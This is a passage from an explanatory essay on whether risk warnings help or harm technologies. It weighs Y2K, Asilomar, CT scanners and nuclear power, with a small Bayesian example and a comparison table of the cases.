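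Programmers who had worked on the Y2K bug were annoyed, since they had found and fixed a great many faults. Some that they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The sceptics have a better argument than the quiet New Year, which is that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed this out in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on old, custom-built software and got corrected programs from the same international suppliers as everyone else.

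A simple example shows why both sides should care so much about the places that did little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the bug is serious. If it is serious, there is a 90% chance of widespread failures without repairs and a 5% chance with them. If it isn't serious, the chance is 1% either way. After a quiet New Year, the chance that the bug was serious is:

- With repairs: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 49%
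- Without repairs: (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 9%

If computers keep working after thorough repairs, that is almost no evidence that the repairs were unnecessary. Strong evidence would be similar computers that kept working although nobody had fixed them. Quiggin's comparison suggests that many small businesses could have waited and fixed things only when they broke. It is weaker evidence about large banks, which had far more old software and far more to lose from a week of failures.

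Asilomar raises the same difficulty. No accident is known to have happened, so the precautions of 1976 may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Officials relaxed the rules because they had learned more about the experiments, and that knowledge is better evidence of the risk than the absence of accidents alone.

People also tend to choose their examples after they know the outcome. Defenders of warnings cite Asilomar because genetic engineering flourished, and critics cite nuclear power because it didn't. Suppose that people warn loudly about 100 technologies, that the warnings have no effect, and that 30 of the technologies fail for other reasons. Critics could still cite the 30 failures as evidence that warnings do harm, and defenders could cite the other 70 as evidence that they don't. A proper test would choose the technologies before looking at their outcomes. The CT study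 comes closest, because it compares similar inventions that the scare affected to different degrees, but it covers only one scare in one industry.

### What separated the helpful cases from the harmful ones

With so few cases, any explanation of why they turned out differently is partly guesswork. The most obvious differences are these:

| Case | Was there a fix? | Who decided? | What did people use instead? |
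|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, sealed rooms and weakened bacteria | Mostly scientists and their funders, with a citizens' panel in Cambridge | Little, since most work soon resumed |
| CT scanners | Yes, alerts and a better way of making images | Manufacturers, doctors and hospitals | Safer scanners and some scans without radiation |
| Existing German reactors | The government chose closure | National politicians under public pressure | Mostly coal, gas and imports |
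| New reactors after Chernobyl | Yes, safer designs, but they were slow and expensive to build | Governments and regulators, with lobbying from competitors | Fossil fuels and older reactors |

Having a fix clearly matters, but it isn't enough. Poberejsky and Gex found that American patenting in the branch of nuclear physics concerned with producing energy fell behind after Three Mile Island. Yet engineers designed much safer reactors after Chernobyl, so by Galasso and Luo's reasoning there should have been plenty of room for innovation. A likely reason patenting lagged is that inventors of safer reactors had hardly any customers. A hospital can replace one scanner and soon notice the benefit, but an electricity company has to spend billions of dollars on a reactor over a decade or more, and regulators can change their requirements during construction. The estimated cost of two reactors in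 Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

The people who decided also had different incentives to keep the technology. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments and hospitals needed scanners, so both had reason to look for precautions they could accept. That could have made them too lenient, and luckily the early experiments were fairly safe. The polymer companies presumably had much less to gain from implants than they could lose in court, so they withdrew. Mining unions and fossil fuel companies stood to gain if nuclear power failed.

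But leaving the decision to people who favour a technology can badly damage it in the long run. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the public came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and too few people making the decisions. The Soviet government waited 36 hours to tell people living near Chernobyl about the disaster. If experts had been open about the danger earlier, they might have found it easier to persuade people later that other reactors were safer.

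The number of deaths depended mostly on what people used instead. A patient who has an ultrasound scan instead of a CT scan avoids radiation and may lose only some detail. When Germany closed its reactors, it got more coal smoke. Before rejecting or delaying a technology, people therefore need to study the risks of its replacement. A strict form of the precautionary principle may not require this.

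The cases also differ in timing. Berg and his colleagues raised concerns before anyone was hurt, whereas the public turned against nuclear power after accidents. The nuclear studies are therefore mainly evidence about how accidents affect a technology, and they can't show that nuclear power would have done better if fewer people had worried beforehand. An official Japanese inquiry concluded that the Fukushima disaster "could and should have" been foreseen and prevented. The plant had a 5.7-metre sea wall and kept its backup generators in basements, and the waves may have reached 14 metres.

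Waves of a similar height hit another nuclear plant, Onagawa, which was closer to the centre of the earthquake. It stood on higher ground, behind a sea wall 14.7 metres high, and its reactors shut down safely. People who had fled the tsunami took shelter there.
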